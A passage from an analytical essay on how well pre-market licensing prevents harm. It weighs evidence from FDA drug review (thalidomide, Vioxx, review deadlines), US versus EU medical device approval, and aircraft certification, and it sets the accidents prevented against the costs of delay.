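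Early human trials (phase I) fall between the first two rows. Toxicity is the main reason for failure in this phase, according to *MitoToxy assay*. The paper also reports that toxicity accounted for 211 of 356 failures before human trials at four large companies. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports that, among drugs that failed between phase II and the application to a regulator, safety accounted for 28% of failures in 2011–2012 and 24% in 2013–2015. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found a much lower share for safety, 3.4% of 28,561 trials that stopped early. It counted individual trials, which often stop for mundane reasons such as a shortage of volunteers.

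It is hard to say how many of these failures were due to the license. Companies ended most of the projects themselves, and fear of lawsuits or of wasting money would have stopped some without any regulator. AstraZeneca, for example, found that at least half of the problems that stopped its drugs in formal animal testing would have shown up in two-week studies or early heart tests. It began running those tests earlier, mainly to save money, and Roberts and colleagues predicted that failures in the formal stage would fall by half. Slides that an AstraZeneca scientist presented at the Brookings Institution's *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2015) show that failure rate falling from 27% in 2005–2010 to 12% in 2011–2014. The company was probably catching many of the same problems earlier, at lower cost. But it was preparing for a stage of testing that regulators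 required, so even these earlier catches were partly due to the license.

The detection rate of a review is the probability that it finds a dangerous flaw that is present. Estimates for animal tests vary widely. A survey of 150 drugs by 12 companies found that animals had shown signs of 71% of the toxic effects later seen in people. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that put the figure at 19% for serious side effects. The lower figure covers side effects discovered after drugs went on sale, so it leaves out dangers that the tests had already caught. Several members of the team that wrote *Need for NAMs* work for groups that oppose animal testing or for companies that sell alternatives.

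Filipova and colleagues also found that about 91% of drugs entering human trials in the 2010s failed to reach the market, compared with 90% in the 1960s. They take this as a sign that animal tests predict human results poorly. These failure rates don't show whether the drugs sold to the public became safer, because a drug that fails in a trial never reaches the public.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

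In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. It checked the flavor, appearance and smell of its Elixir Sulfanilamide but ran no safety tests, and the law required none. The elixir killed 105 people, 34 of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it had none.

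Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A company now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Licensing works very well against fast-acting poisons like diethylene glycol. The chemical kills laboratory animals within days, so even a crude test would have revealed the danger and kept the elixir out of pharmacies. Licensing could plausibly prevent close to 100% of such poisonings, as long as someone does the testing. About 70 children died in the Gambia in 2022 after taking cough syrups contaminated with the same kind of poison, because nobody had checked the ingredients properly.

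The harm from thalidomide was much harder to detect. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it went on sale in Britain in 1958. Neither country required a license for new drugs at the time. Doctors also recommended it to pregnant women for nausea, and taking it early in pregnancy could stop a baby's arms and legs from developing. West Germany had about 5,000 affected children and Britain about 2,000, many of whom died in infancy. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States.

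The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was too thin and kept asking for more. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. The application was still pending in November 1961, when a German pediatrician linked the drug to birth defects and its manufacturer, Grünenthal, stopped selling it.

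The United States had more than four times as many births as either Britain or West Germany. It would have had roughly 9,000 affected children at the British rate and about 22,000 at the West German rate. It had 17, which is an efficacy of 99.8% measured against the British rate.

That figure overstates what Kelsey's review achieved. If the FDA had approved the drug promptly, Americans could have bought it for about a year before the warning, compared with four years in West Germany. She therefore protected fewer children, though probably still thousands.

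The FDA did not detect that thalidomide caused birth defects. Kelsey was worried mainly about nerve damage in adults, and no required test looked for birth defects. American children were safe because the company had to wait for permission, and while it waited, women in other countries took the drug and the birth defects appeared there. If every country had waited for another to go first, the disaster would have happened in the first one to approve thalidomide. The episode is good evidence that a license can prevent harm that reviewers haven't identified, but only if the harm is discovered somewhere else first. It is not evidence of how often this happens, since people remember thalidomide precisely because the FDA made the right decision.

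The American license also had a large gap, because the law did not require the FDA's permission to test a drug on patients. Richardson-Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, and about 20,000 patients took them. Most of the 17 American cases came from these tablets, and the rest from tablets that people had obtained abroad.

### Stricter rules after 1962

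In 1962 Congress closed this gap by passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which gave the FDA authority over human trials. The law also required the agency to explicitly approve each drug before a company could sell it, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The last requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

The best-known study of the amendments is by the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1973 he compared what consumers gained from having fewer ineffective drugs on the market with what they lost because effective drugs never arrived, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that he found the amendments halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion that didn't work. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million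 a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

The number of new drugs fell from an average of 50 a year in 1955–1960 to 17 a year in 1965–1970, according to the Cato Institute. Some decline was likely anyway, because the late 1950s were an unusually productive time for drug research. Economists who compared the United States with Britain found that research became less productive in both countries, though the American decline was steeper. The amendments therefore probably explain part of the fall.

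Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is more doubtful. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) is a comment on it in the journal that published the original study. Peltzman's method infers a drug's value from the demand for it, which works only if doctors soon stop prescribing ineffective drugs. Doctors often can't tell which drugs are ineffective, because many patients get better without treatment and others get worse despite a good drug. This is the main reason for running controlled trials. If ineffective drugs could keep selling for years, Peltzman's method would miss much of the benefit of removing them.

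Even if Peltzman was right, his result is weak evidence about how well a license prevents disasters. The FDA had been reviewing the safety of new drugs since 1938, so his study measured the effect of making an existing license stricter, mostly in a way unrelated to safety.

Another comparison that critics make has the same problem. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA causes more deaths than it prevents, and cites off-label prescribing as part of its evidence. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never reviewed, so this part of the market is relatively unregulated. Off-label prescribing is a reasonable test of whether the agency should check effectiveness separately for each use. But every drug prescribed this way has already passed a safety review for its original purpose, so the comparison can't show what would happen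 without one.

Withdrawals for safety reasons are closer to the outcome that matters here. *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna, 1984) compares the two countries from 1964 to 1983, when the United States was approving fewer new drugs than Britain. If stricter American review was filtering out dangerous drugs, the United States should have had fewer safety withdrawals. Of the drugs introduced in that period, companies or regulators discontinued five in the United States and eight in Britain amid questions about their safety, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among drugs introduced after 1974, there were four such discontinuations in the United States and three in Britain.

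About 2% of all the new drugs ended this way. The stricter country may have avoided a few bad drugs just because it approved fewer drugs overall. Leakage between the two markets also makes the comparison harder.

*Drug safety discontinuations in the United Kingdom, the United States, and Spain* (Bakke, Manocchia and colleagues, 1995) extended the comparison to a third country and to the years through 1993. Adding countries gives more data, but a country with poor monitoring can have few withdrawals even when drugs injure many patients.

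### Faster reviews

By 1991 an FDA review took 33 months on average. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA later promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs.

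Deadlines put pressure on drug reviewers at a known date, so researchers can test whether drugs approved just before a deadline have more safety problems later. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group, but withdrawals are so rare that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. *News Briefs* lists some of the withdrawn drugs that the FDA had approved at the deadline, including the painkiller Vioxx, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol.

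FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and defended the overall pattern. The exchange could not settle the question because there were only a handful of withdrawals, and moving one or two drugs between groups changes the result considerably.

A later study with more events does support them. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

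Speed alone does not seem to be the problem, because drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events. Perhaps reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear and take until the deadline when it isn't. In that case, the drugs approved near the deadline were riskier from the start, and more time might have helped only some of them. A trial that randomly assigned drugs to longer or shorter reviews could separate these explanations, but no regulator has run one.

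*The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious side effects. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) compared this kind of harm with the benefit of earlier access. It estimated that the user-fee laws were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, which it converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn cost at most 56,000 years of life.

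The benefits of faster review in this estimate exceed the harm by at least 84,000 years of life. The harm may be above the upper limit, because drugs that stay on the market with a new warning also injure people, and they far outnumber withdrawn drugs. The benefits are uncertain too, since Philipson and colleagues, like Peltzman, inferred them from what people paid for drugs. Still, the harm would have to be about two and a half times their upper limit to equal even the low estimate of the benefit.

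### Harms that pass through the trials

Trials cover too few people, and too few kinds of people, to reveal every side effect, as the US Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs* (1982). Later data support this. In Downing's sample, 32% of drugs had at least one safety event after approval, over a typical follow-up of almost 12 years. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety announcements and only three withdrawals. The first event took a median of 4.2 years to appear.

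Newer results for drugs that the FDA approves on early evidence are consistent with this. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 69% of them, with a median of 2.2 years to the first action. That percentage is not directly comparable to Downing's 32%, because it includes more routine additions to the label. Two of the 52 left the market for safety reasons, a higher proportion than Downing's three of 222, but far too few to draw a conclusion from. People with advanced cancer may reasonably accept risks that would be unacceptable in a painkiller.

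A new warning often means that monitoring is working, but many patients may have taken the drug by then. How many depends largely on how easy the harm is to see. A rare and distinctive harm is easier to spot once a drug is in wide use. Thalidomide's birth defects were so unusual that a few doctors noticed a cluster. Trials may miss such a harm. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the risk could still be 1 in 1,000.

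Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused a harm that was much harder to notice. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. But it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common among older people with arthritis. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient had a heart attack would have had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

The size of the effect became clear in a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. The trial had 2,586 patients, some of whom took the drug for up to three years. Patients on Vioxx had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, or 1.5 per 100 patients per year, compared with 26, or 0.78 per 100, among those on the placebo. The difference appeared only after about 18 months. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug in September 2004.

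These numbers are close to the 46 and 23 events in the power calculation for core melts. At the rates in the colon trial, observing that many events takes roughly 3,000 patient-years in each group. A company that tested 2,500 patients on the drug and 2,500 on a placebo for three months each would expect about nine events in the drug group and five in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the extra risk appears only after 18 months, the company would expect no difference.

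Merck's trials before approval included about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no clear increase in heart attacks. Those trials could have missed the heart attack risk even if they were carefully designed and honestly run. To find it in advance, the FDA would have had to require trials of thousands of patients over several years for every painkiller, to look for a harm it had no strong reason to expect.

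But as early as 2000, a trial with about 8,000 patients found that people on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as people on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA did not change the label until April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for another two and a half years. As at the Davis-Besse reactor, the regulator had the evidence and the power to act but was slow to do so.

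David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, later estimated with colleagues that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure is several times the number of children harmed by thalidomide worldwide. The FDA's review had blocked thalidomide, which did obvious harm, but it let through Vioxx, which harmed more people in a way that was almost undetectable in the statistics.

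### The cost of waiting

An agency that approved no drugs would have a perfect record if people judged it only by the accidents it prevented. Patients would die of diseases that the unapproved drugs could have treated, but nobody would report those deaths as side effects. If a drug will save 10,000 lives a year, a review that takes a year longer than necessary results in 10,000 avoidable deaths. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that speeding up the approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

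Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked how strict the FDA should be, in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* A trial can lead the agency to approve a drug that doesn't work or to reject one that does. If the agency demands stronger evidence, it makes the first mistake less often and the second more often. The best standard keeps the expected harm as low as possible:

Expected harm = (1 − q) × a × B + q × b × M

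Here q is the probability that the drug works, a is the chance that the agency approves a drug that doesn't work, and b is the chance that it rejects one that does. B is the harm from approving a bad drug, and M is the harm from rejecting a good one. Isakov and colleagues estimated B and M using data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial, whatever the disease. "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" estimates that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, is between 23.9% and 27.8%, because these patients lose much more from missing an effective drug than from taking an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

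A simplified version shows how strongly the answer depends on the two harms. Take a trial that, at the usual 2.5%, would wrongly reject 10% of effective drugs, and suppose that half of all candidates work. Keeping the size of the trial fixed, the best standard is:

| Which mistake does more harm | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a good drug, by 10 times | 18% | 1% |
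| Both do equal harm | 5% | 5% |
| Approving a bad drug, by 100 times | 0.1% | 42% |

In the last case, the agency should reject 42% of the drugs that would have worked, even though each of those rejections does harm. A bigger trial would reduce both kinds of mistake, but it would delay every good drug. So a regime that prevents catastrophes very effectively may also block much that is useful, and a count of accidents won't include that loss.

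## Medical devices approved under two regimes

From the 1990s until 2021, a company with a new stent or heart valve usually needed much stronger clinical evidence to sell it in the United States than in the European Union. Devices are a better test of strict approval than drugs or reactors, because researchers can compare the same or similar products under two standards in the same years. Stricter approval probably reduces safety problems in new high-risk devices, though the best-known estimate may overstate the effect. For older and simpler devices, the threat of lawsuits seems to protect patients at least as well as regulatory review does.

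### Two routes to market

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured several thousand women. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, can generally go on sale without a review. For a Class II device, such as an infusion pump, the manufacturer usually has to show only that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a route known as 510(k). Class III devices, which sustain life or could do serious harm, generally need premarket approval. Approval usually requires randomized trials with thousands of patients, according to *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020). But *From Registry to Reality* notes that only a minority of manufacturers seeking premarket approval have to run randomized, blinded trials, so the American standard varies a lot between devices.

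In Europe, the manufacturer chose and hired one of more than 70 private certification companies, called notified bodies. One certificate allowed the device to be sold throughout the EU. Class III devices needed some testing in people, but *Europeans are left to their own devices* explains that the tests did not have to be randomized or measure whether patients benefited. If the device resembled an existing one, a review of the published literature was enough. Grennan and Town compare the European requirements to phases I and II of a drug trial, and the US requirements to all three phases.

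High-risk devices sold in both the United States and Europe reached American patients an average of 43 months later than European patients, according to the Boston Consulting Group's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012). The FDA's review took about 17 months longer than the European one, and the rest of the delay arose before companies applied.

The EU chose lighter rules because it had just finished a long and frustrating effort to harmonize food and drug rules and wanted to avoid another bureaucratic approval system. It used the same approach for toys and pressure vessels. The comparison is more credible because the difference in rules had little to do with the devices or how safe they were.

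The EU tightened its rules in 2017 with Regulation 2017/745, which requires more clinical data on high-risk devices before and after they go on sale. The regulation began to apply in 2021, but the notified bodies could not keep up, and the EU extended the transition periods several times, according to *Medical devices*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists delays in patients' access to devices among the problems the proposal is meant to address. The long transition also makes it harder to measure the effect of stricter approval by comparing results before and after the regulation.

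### Two studies that disagree

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues followed 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010 (*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, 2016). By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices that Europe approved first (27%) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 that the United States approved first (14%). After adjusting for differences such as the type of device and the size of the company, a device that Europe approved first was about three times as likely, at any given time, to have its first alert or recall (hazard ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

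If strictness caused the whole difference, approving devices under the American standard first would reduce these events by about 66% (confidence interval 29% to 84%).

Strictness probably did not cause all of the difference. Companies may take their most novel and least proven designs to Europe first, and those would have more problems under any regulator. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the regulatory route, which is only a rough measure of novelty. Of the 232 devices, 103 had no American approval. Some of these may have been weak products that their makers expected the FDA to reject. A strict license does keep such products out, but that is different from making a given device safer.

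A hazard ratio also doesn't account for how many patients received each device, only for how long it has been on sale, and a defect is more likely to show up in a widely used device. The order of approval means little for some of the sample. Among devices approved in both places, 40% went through the 510(k) route, where the typical gap between approvals was only a month, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. For devices that needed a new premarket approval, the typical gap was 36 months.

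*EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall, 2011) had found no difference between Europe and the United States, estimating about 21 serious recalls a year in each from 2005 to 2009. AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association, paid for the study. The American count came from the FDA's public records. Europe had no equivalent database, so the three consultants, who worked for BCG, examined 849 of the 1,412 safety reports listed by the European Commission. They judged 63 to be comparable to the FDA's most serious class of recall and scaled this up to 105 over five years.

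They acknowledge that they could not calculate recall rates, because nobody published the number of devices on sale in Europe. If Europe had more devices, as they expected, the same number of recalls would mean a lower rate there. But European reporting was also patchy. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that British safety notices from manufacturers rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices can't have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so the number of notices mostly reflects how much manufacturers reported.

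The two studies also covered different devices. Hwang and colleagues followed new devices in three fields, where the American and European standards differed most. Davis and colleagues counted recalls of almost every kind of device, including catheters and infusion pumps, and many of these were sold in both places. A large effect on novel devices could easily go unnoticed in such a total. Suppose novel high-risk devices account for a tenth of serious American recalls, and for three times as many recalls in Europe. The European total would then be about 25 a year instead of 21, a difference that could be due to chance even over five years.

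Davis and colleagues provide evidence that the 66% figure may be too high. They attributed 46% of serious European recalls to problems that a review before approval should find, such as design errors and inadequate instructions. The rest came mainly from faults in manufacturing, supplies and sterilization. If that split also holds for novel devices, even a perfect review could not have prevented 66% of the recalls. Novel devices may well have more design errors than average, but an efficacy below 50% seems more plausible, and it is well within the confidence interval.

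In 2012 the FDA published 12 examples of devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not, according to FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012). Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. BCG fairly objected that the FDA gave no rate. It also pointed out that, among devices the FDA approved between 2008 and 2011, only two had a recall or safety problem in Europe before the American approval. This count is weak evidence that Europe's system was safe, because the FDA would probably not have approved a device that had done obvious harm in Europe, so such devices would be missing from BCG's sample.

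### How much testing is worth the wait

Recalls measure only the benefit of strictness. Grennan and Town also estimated its drawbacks, using data on coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The data covered monthly prices and quantities at 788 American and European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. But American stents had typically been tested in trials totaling 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for stents entering the European market whose makers had published a trial.

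Doctors in Europe often used a stent while its American trial was still running, so Grennan and Town could see how doctors responded as the trial produced results. Use of these stents grew and became steadier over time. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern, which suggests that doctors learned from the trials and hardly at all from their own experience.

In the model, each stent has a true quality that doctors can only estimate, and testing narrows their uncertainty:

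Variance of the uncertainty after T extra months of trials = 1 ÷ (10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T)

The 10.4 represents what doctors know about stents in general, the 18.8 is the information from European testing, and each month of American trials adds another 1.6. Doctors choose the stent that looks best, which is often one they have overestimated, so the chosen stent tends to be worse than they expected. Grennan and Town put a dollar value on this disappointment:

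| Testing before sale | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Average disappointment per stent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | $560 |
| 12 more months of trials | 0.14 | $348 |
| 24 more months of trials | 0.12 | $252 |

The European tests provide the largest gain, and each further year of trials adds less than the one before. Every extra month delays patients' access to new stents and costs the manufacturer about $1.6 million, an expense that keeps some stents off the market. The total benefit to patients and companies is highest with about 16 or 17 months of trials beyond the European requirement. Grennan and Town could not statistically distinguish American policy from this optimum. The result contrasts with Peltzman's finding that the 1962 drug amendments did more harm than good, though the two studies cover different products and periods.

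Europe also benefited from the extra trials that the United States required. Without them, the total benefit from stents in Europe would have been 6.4% lower. When Grennan and Town accounted for the information Europe got from these trials, the best amount of extra testing for Europe fell to between 6 and 13 months.

The best amount of extra testing also depends on how informative the trials are. If a month of trials provided only a fifth as much information, the best amount would be at most one extra month, because a longer delay would not be worth it. If it provided five times as much, the best amount would be about 10 months, because doctors would learn what they needed sooner. If data collected after approval were as informative as a trial and cost nothing, Europe would need no extra trials before approval.

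Grennan and Town, like Peltzman, infer a product's value from what people chose to use. As a check, they found that patients in trials tended to need fewer repeat procedures with the stents their model rated highly. A more important limitation is that both regions required similar engineering and manufacturing information to show basic safety, so the study measures only the value of finding out how well a stent works.

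### When lawsuits replace approval

The FDA has sometimes moved whole types of device into a lower class, which shows what happens when approval is relaxed within one country. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these devices with similar ones whose class did not change. Moving from Class III to Class II, as soft contact lenses did, greatly increased the number of new products. These moves had no statistically significant effect on serious injuries, but there were only 12 of them, and Rogers's preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalizations.

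More surprisingly, when devices such as ventilator tubing moved from Class II to Class I and no longer needed a review, reports of hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Deaths also seemed to fall, although there had been only about one every five years per type of device.

Rogers attributes the improvement to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, a manufacturer whose Class II device had FDA clearance could often use that clearance as a defense in court. Moving a device to Class I removed both the review and the defense. Larger firms then became much more likely to file patents that emphasized safety. Smaller firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy, responded less, as we would expect if fear of lawsuits made companies more careful. A round of deregulation in 2015 covered devices that no longer had the legal defense. Removing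 their review had no detectable effect on safety, which suggests that the review had done very little to make those devices safer.

Companies facing more lawsuits may instead have become less willing to report injuries. Rogers considers this unlikely because the rules on reporting serious events are strict and because nothing changed in 2015. But the companies' exposure to lawsuits did not change in 2015 either, so their incentive to hide injuries would have stayed the same. The patents do not depend on injury reports, so they are better evidence that companies worked harder on safety.

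Rogers also found that relaxing approval was safer for older types of device, whose ways of failing were already well known. Moving a type from Class III to Class II was estimated to raise the share of reports that were serious if the type had been on the market for less than about 30 years, and to lower it if the type was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. These ages are approximate because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered data.

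Liability can therefore replace approval when a product is familiar, its injuries can be traced to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can pay for them. An approval that shields companies from lawsuits may make such products more dangerous. Liability can't replace approval for the largest catastrophes, because the manufacturer couldn't pay for the harm. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their safety.

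### Common harms and rare ones

Device recalls are so common that they are weak evidence about catastrophes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports that 10.7% of orthopedic devices and 16.1% of radiology devices in a US sample from 2008 to 2017 had a recall. Many recalls involve little danger. Even a badly designed implant usually injures patients one at a time, so the manufacturer can often withdraw it before most potential victims receive one.

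The comparisons also depended on harms being this frequent. If only one device in a thousand had failed badly enough to count, Hwang and colleagues' sample of 309 devices would probably have included no such failures.

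## Aircraft certification

Regulators approve an airliner's design only if they accept that each possible catastrophic failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test could establish that in advance, but the record of modern airliners suggests that the approvals have usually been right. The best explanation is that new airliners differ only slightly from older ones that have flown millions of hours, and certification has probably helped keep the changes small. It is much harder to say how much certification has contributed to the long fall in airline deaths, because there are no uncertified airliners for comparison.

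### Permission at every level

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design. To get one, the company must show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the FAA's standards. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, reports that this takes hundreds of specialists several years. In one test, engineers run an engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon.

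The factory then needs a production certificate, which depends on its quality control. Each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is in safe condition. Airlines also need a certificate, and the FAA examines their maintenance, training and procedures before issuing one. Pilots and mechanics need personal licenses. These layers catch different faults. A new Boeing 737 MAX that lost a panel over Oregon in January 2024 was apparently missing bolts, a fault that even a perfect review of the design would not have found.

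The FAA keeps its authority over an aircraft type after the first sale. When a fault emerges, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, which every owner of that type must obey to keep flying it. It can also suspend the type certificate, as it did with the DC-10 for five weeks in 1979, after an engine tore off one in Chicago and the crash killed 273 people.

### Where one in a billion comes from

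A catastrophic failure condition is one that would probably destroy the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls. The rules require such conditions to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Under the European definition, which the training company Sassofia (2024) reproduces, the condition should not be expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. The rules also prohibit any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

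The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the origin of the number. Past experience implied about four accidents per 10 million flight hours from failures of aircraft systems, roughly 10% of all accidents. The aim was to get below one. Assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the total:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

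This limit is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates about a 10% chance that a condition at the limit occurs at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 conditions at the limit, the fleet would average about ten catastrophes over that period. An airliner can have a good record only if most of its conditions are well inside the limit.

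To show compliance, manufacturers multiply failure probabilities, as engineers do for reactors. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems that each fail independently once per 1,000 flight hours, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers both how to do such a calculation and how to justify its assumptions. Those assumptions can be badly wrong. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached an airport, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

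### Fifty years of safer flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on it. Fortune (2025) and MIT News report their results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
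| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of dying in a crash on a given flight has roughly halved every decade. At the rate of the 1970s, someone who took one flight a day would have had an even chance of dying in a crash within about 660 years. At the latest rate, which covers a period that includes both fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, it would take about 26,000 years.

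Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year, and at the 2018–2022 death rate about 365 of them would die in a typical year. The total for 2025 was close to that, and two disasters accounted for 289 of the deaths. In January an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, and in June an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad. The two disasters also killed crew members, soldiers and people on the ground. They made many people doubt that flying was still getting safer, but one year is too little data to show whether the improvement has stopped.

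Pessimism about the trend has been wrong before. The FAA's *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002) warned that progress had slowed because the industry had already made many of the biggest improvements. But the risk fell almost threefold from 1998–2007 to 2008–2017.

Clearfield and Tilcsik (2018), in *Why flying is safer than ever*, credit the improvement in airline safety to good management and design more than strict government policy. They note that the trend long predates the presidency of Donald Trump, who attributed the absence of deaths on commercial passenger jets in 2017 to being "very strict on Commercial Aviation". *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* also credits better weather forecasts, navigation aids, air traffic control, crew training and maintenance.

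The early history also suggests that licensing alone is not enough to prevent accidents. Congress introduced federal licensing of aircraft and pilots in 1926, but there were still 51 fatal airline accidents in 1929. Downer notes in a book review that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. Inspectors could enforce only what engineers knew about keeping aircraft in the air, and in 1929 engineers knew little about it.

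### Aircraft without a type certificate

Small aircraft that hobbyists build, mostly from kits, are the closest thing to an unlicensed comparison group. An American who does more than half of the construction work can fly the aircraft without a type certificate. The FAA checks the builder's records and inspects the finished aircraft once. The builder then test-flies it away from populated areas, usually for 25 to 40 hours, and certifies that the tests are complete. The FAA does not have to review the test plan or the results.

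NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), from the agency that investigates American air accidents, compared these aircraft with similar factory-built ones on personal and business flights:

| | Amateur-built | Factory-built |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2010 | 21.2 | 9.5 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2010 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Share of fatal accidents that began with a mechanical failure, 2001–2010 | 24% | 12% |
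| Share of accident aircraft with under 10 hours of flight, 2001–2010 | 9% | 0.3% |
| Accident pilots' median hours in that type of aircraft, 2001–2010 | 61 | 152 |

If the missing certificates caused the whole difference, full certification would reduce the rate of fatal accidents by about 70%. Australian data suggest an even larger gap. *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, found that amateur-built aircraft had fatal and serious-injury accidents at more than five times the rate of certified aircraft.

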